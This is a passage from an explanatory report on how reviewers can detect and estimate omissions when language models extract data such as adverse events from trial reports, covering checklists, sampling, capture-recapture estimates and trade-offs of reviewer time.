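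**"Not found" entries** make a blank field easier to check. If the model must write "not found" and name the pages it searched, the reviewer has a specific statement to verify. On the form in Vivekanantha and colleagues' study, "not reported" was a correct answer when the paper lacked the information. The instructions in the planned trial of Claude Sonnet 4.6 also give the model a second place to look, such as the registry entry when a trial report doesn't state its primary outcome.

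An open list has no fields to leave blank, so someone has to create them, for instance by asking the model for the adverse events in each body system. If the model writes "none found" for three body systems, the reviewer might spend three minutes searching for events in each and find two omissions. A reviewer who checks only the empty categories will still miss an omitted case of fainting if the model has listed dizziness under "nervous system". If the model also lists the pages it searched, that list may be wrong, since the model generates it like any other output.

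**Fact checklists** can come from the source, as in Fox and colleagues' list-then-check methods, which caught about a quarter to a third of the notes with an omission. For a drug trial, a reviewer could also use the drug's known side effects. Suppose the checklist has 30 side effects and the model's list is missing ten of them. Searching the report for each of the ten, including synonyms such as "syncope", takes a minute and finds three omissions. The checklist won't include unexpected side effects, which may be the most important kind.

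A longer checklist finds more omissions but also raises more false alarms. When Fox and colleagues' four-step method also counted facts one grade below critical, detection rose from 24.6% to 59.0%, but false alarms rose from 2.7% to 35.7%, because good notes often leave such facts out. Such false alarms should be less of a problem for a list that is meant to be complete.

The table compares the options for the running example, assuming that the reviewer makes no mistakes. It counts only the reviewer's time. The last three rows depend on the guesses above about where the omissions are.

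| Check | Time | Finds "seizures" | Omissions found | Recall afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked entries | 17 min | Yes | 0 | 82.5% |
| Full re-reading | 60 min | Yes | 7 | 100% |
| Second extraction by a person | 84 min | Yes | 7 | 100% |
| Second extraction by a model, differences checked | 5.5 min | Yes | 3 | 90% |
| Reading five pages | 15 min | No | 4 | 92.5% |
| "None found" entries | 9 min | No | 2 | 87.5% |
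| Checklist of known side effects | 10 min | No | 3 | 90% |

The quick checks may find the same omissions, so using several together may recover fewer than the sum of what each finds alone. If a second model and a checklist of known side effects both recover only the three most familiar events, using both gains nothing over using one.

### Making the list too long on purpose

Deleting a false entry takes 30 seconds, but finding an omission takes 8.6 minutes of reading. It can therefore make sense to have the model list doubtful items and let a person delete the wrong ones. Checking 17 doubtful items takes about as long as finding one omission, so listing an item saves time on average if it has more than about a 6% chance of being real (0.5 minutes / 8.6 minutes). This is a version of the reporting threshold, with penalties measured in minutes of the reviewer's time.

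Suppose a more inclusive extraction of the trial report returns 60 entries, 38 real and 22 false. Checking them takes 30 minutes. If the reviewer deletes all 22 false entries, precision is 100% and recall is 95%. This check takes 13 minutes longer than checking the original list and yields five more events.

This works only if the reviewer deletes the false entries. The physicians who edited AI-drafted replies to patients caught about 35% of the factual errors. A reviewer with that catch rate would leave about 14 of the 22 false entries in place, and precision would be 73%, far below that of the unchecked original list. But false entries would be much more common than in the original list, which may keep the reviewer alert.

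One way to get a longer list is to run the same model several times and keep everything it returns. In Chen and colleagues' spelling test, sixteen attempts raised the 72B model's recall from 54% to 84%. Recall reached 64% after two attempts, 71% after four and 80% after eight, so the last eight added only four points.

Another option is to combine two models' outputs. In the running example, the combined list has 38 entries, 36 of them real, and takes 19 minutes to check in full. Li and colleagues merged three models' answers mainly by majority vote, which is good for settling conflicting values but can discard an item that only one model found. The merged output's recall was 14.3 points higher than GPT-4o-mini's alone and 3.8 points higher than Gemini's, but 0.3 points lower than Grok's.

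Reviewers can also prompt the model to extract more. It is better to start by naming the wanted outcomes, as Li and colleagues did in their customised prompts, than by enforcing a minimum number of items, as Barali and Paudel did, because that minimum made nine in ten lists too long.

Having a model remove obvious errors before a person sees the longer list adds a filter, and each filter loses some real items. Overall recall is the product of the recall at each stage. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, give an example from legal discovery, where the parties to a lawsuit search large collections of files for relevant documents. If a keyword search finds 70% of the relevant documents, software keeps 80% of those, and human reviewers keep 75% of the relevant documents that remain, overall recall is 42%.

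The same can happen in extraction. If the longer list has 95% recall, and a model filter keeps 90% of its real items, and a person keeps 95% of those, then final recall is 81%. This is slightly worse than the original list's 82.5% and takes considerably more work.

### When a model filters its own samples

When Chen and colleagues pooled ten lists from a model and had the same model filter them, the filtered list usually had a lower F1 than a single attempt. The table shows how precision and recall changed.

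| Model | One attempt (precision / recall) | Ten attempts pooled | Pool after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13% / 28% | 7% / 43% | 12% / 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% / 34% | 10% / 55% | 16% / 49% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14% / 40% | 6% / 52% | 17% / 39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12% / 42% | 5% / 49% | 9% / 44% |

The paper's caption almost certainly mislabels these results as coming from the spelling test. The single attempts have F1 scores of 0.17 to 0.23, close to the same models' 0.15 to 0.25 on synonyms and mostly far below their 0.26 to 0.48 on spelling. Pooled recall is also too low for the spelling test, where the 72B model found 80% of the right words in eight attempts, compared with 49% in ten attempts in these results.

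The test therefore probably used synonyms, which makes it less relevant to extraction. A model has to rely on its training to judge whether a word can have a certain meaning, but it can use the sentence on page 14 to judge whether fainting belongs on the list. As with the other synonym results, the precision figures are minimums.

The 7B model also had a useful result that F1 doesn't show. After filtering, its recall was 49%, compared with 34% for one attempt, and its precision was only three points lower. Someone who planned to check the list by hand might well accept the lower precision to get the higher recall. The 3B model, by contrast, discarded more than half of the correct words in its pool.

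Giving a person the whole unfiltered pool would not have worked well either. Only about one in 22 words in the 72B model's pool was correct. At 30 seconds per word, a reviewer would spend 11 minutes checking for each correct word, longer than the 8.6 minutes it takes to find an omission by reading in the running example. More samples are worth having only while a reasonable share of the items they add are real.

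### Estimating omissions from a sample

A reviewer may be able to read all of one report, but not thousands. With thousands, checking a random sample can show roughly how much the extraction missed, although it won't find most of the missing items.

Suppose a model extracts items from a large collection of documents but finds none in 10,000 of the passages. A reviewer reads a random sample of 300 of those passages and finds that the model missed an item in three of them. This 1% rate suggests about 100 missed items in the 10,000 passages, if no passage has more than one. But with only three misses in the sample, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 20 to 290.

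At a minute per passage, checking the sample of 300 takes five hours, compared with 167 hours for all 10,000. Even if the sample contains no missed items, the full set could still contain up to about 100, at 95% confidence.

Lawyers use the same method in discovery. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant. A sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points at 95% confidence, which led to what the paper calls an "odd fixation" on that number. One stopping rule ends a review after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 more for each relevant document found.

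Two percentage points can be a lot when omissions are rare, since 2% of 10,000 passages is 200 items. Grossman and Cormack warn that the margin of error for recall is several times larger than the one people quote for the sample. If the model had correctly extracted 900 items, the estimate of 100 omissions would give 90% recall, but the range of 20 to 290 would give 76% to 98%. A sample of 2,400 passages with the same 1% hit rate would narrow this to about 86% to 93%, but would take 40 hours to review. Grossman and Cormack say such samples may identify a major failure but can't guarantee success.

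The estimate also depends on how many of the missed items the readers catch. If they find only 60% of those in the sampled passages, three hits represent five missed items, and the estimate should be about 167 instead of 100. Readers who know that the model extracted nothing from a passage may expect to find nothing. Grossman and Cormack compare such readers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people who knew the answer.

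A simple precaution is to mix in passages from which the model did extract something, without telling the readers which are which. If the readers find 45 of 50 known items, their catch rate is about 90%, and dividing the estimate of omissions by 0.9 corrects for their misses. This correction is likely too small, because items the model missed are probably harder for people to find as well.

Mixing in those passages also helps reviewers catch partial omissions. If a passage mentions both dizziness and fainting but the model extracted only dizziness, a sample of passages with no extractions would never reveal the missing item. Legal reviewers have less of this problem because they classify each document as a whole.

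When an item requires judgement, some apparent omissions will be disagreements between people. Grossman and Cormack note that if one expert judges every document in a collection and is scored against a second expert's independent judgements, recall and precision of about 65% would be a good result. Someone checking a sample can't usefully estimate omissions if they disagree that often with the person who wrote the instructions.

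### Estimating omissions from two lists

Two extractions of the same document allow another estimate, using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch is marked. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake.

For the trial report, the first list has 33 correct events, the second has 30, and 27 are on both. If the two extractions are independent, the second should find the same share of the first list's events as of all events:

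Shared items / first list = second list / total

Total = first list × second list / shared items = 33 × 30 / 27 = 36.7

The real total is 40. The two lists together contain 36 different events, so four are missing, but the estimate implies that less than one is.

The estimate is too low because the extractions aren't independent: both models find the easy events and miss the hard ones. The second model found 30 of the 40 events (75%), but 27 of the 33 on the first list (82%). If the lists were independent, about 25 events would be on both, and the estimate would be 39.6. An overlap of 27 instead of 25 is enough to make the combined list look almost complete.

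This happens with real models too. In Vivekanantha and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 answered 328 of 384 fields fully correctly and Gemini 3 Pro answered 326, with 315 in common. The formula gives a total of 339.5 (328 × 326 / 315). At least one model was fully correct in 339 fields, so by this estimate almost nothing is left to find. But neither model got the other 45 fields fully right.

The two-list estimate is therefore best read as a minimum. If it is well above the number of items found, the extraction is probably incomplete. If it is close to that number, the extraction may be complete, or both extractors may have missed the same items. A person and a model will probably miss fewer of the same items than two similar models would, so their lists should give a better estimate.

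Only correct items should go into the formula. With the false entries left in, the running example gives 34 × 31 / 27 = 39.0. That is closer to 40 only because one error happens to offset another. A list with many false entries would make the estimated total far too high.

With more than two lists, Chao's estimator uses the number of items that appear only once or twice:

Total = items found + (items found once)² / (2 × items found twice)

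Suppose five passes find 37 different real events, four of which appear in only one pass and another four in exactly two. The estimated total is 37 + 16/8, or 39. Many events that appear in only one pass suggest that there are others no pass has found. The estimate is a minimum if some events are harder to find than others.

*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies the method to document searches, so that reviewers can stop once they have probably found enough. In simulations, a cautious version based on the 95% confidence interval reached about the same recall as earlier methods with less reviewing. This result is encouraging for searches of large collections, but the simulations did not test fact extraction by language models, which may be more likely to miss the same facts as each other.

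### Which error deserves the time

Grossman and Cormack point out that even a precise estimate of recall doesn't show whether finding the remaining items is worth the effort. That depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

If a reviewer has time either to check the 34 entries or to read the trial report, checking the entries prevents more harm per minute only if a false entry does at least twice as much harm as an omission (7 × 17/60 = 1.98).

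In a search for rare side effects, an omission is usually worse than a hallucination. If a model's list invents seizures and omits fainting, a doctor can look up seizures in the report and find nothing, but has no reason to look up fainting. The invented seizures could be worse for someone about to quote the list in a patient leaflet, particularly if the missing events are mild.

Pooling results from several trials is a harder case. A wrong number of deaths can distort the average. A missing number makes the average less precise, and also biases it if the results that are hard to extract differ from the rest. A reviewer who checks only the extracted numbers would not notice that bias.

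Li and colleagues propose standards based on how reviewers will use the data:

| Data | Target recall | Target precision | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background details, such as location | 80% | 90% | Optional, unless the model reports low confidence |
| Judgements of study quality | 85% | 95% | A person interprets vague or implicit reporting |
| Statistical results | 90% | 95% | A person must verify them |

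It makes sense to spend the most time on the numbers that determine a review's conclusions. But every precision target is higher than the matching recall target, even though low recall was the models' main problem. The rule for background details also misses omitted values, because the check is triggered by a confidence level, and the models gave one only for values they extracted.

Some omissions matter little. Roitblat (2021), in *FOMO*, asks whether the documents missed by a legal search with 80% recall justify the burden of looking for more. They may not if they only repeat what the found documents contain. Omissions from a list of distinct adverse events matter more, because each missing event appears nowhere else on the list.

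The paralegal who needs the renewal date from each of 200 leases doesn't have to reread every lease to find omissions, because a missing date leaves a blank. A plausible wrong date is more dangerous. Checking 200 linked dates at 30 seconds each takes 100 minutes, and the paralegal can then search the leases with blanks.
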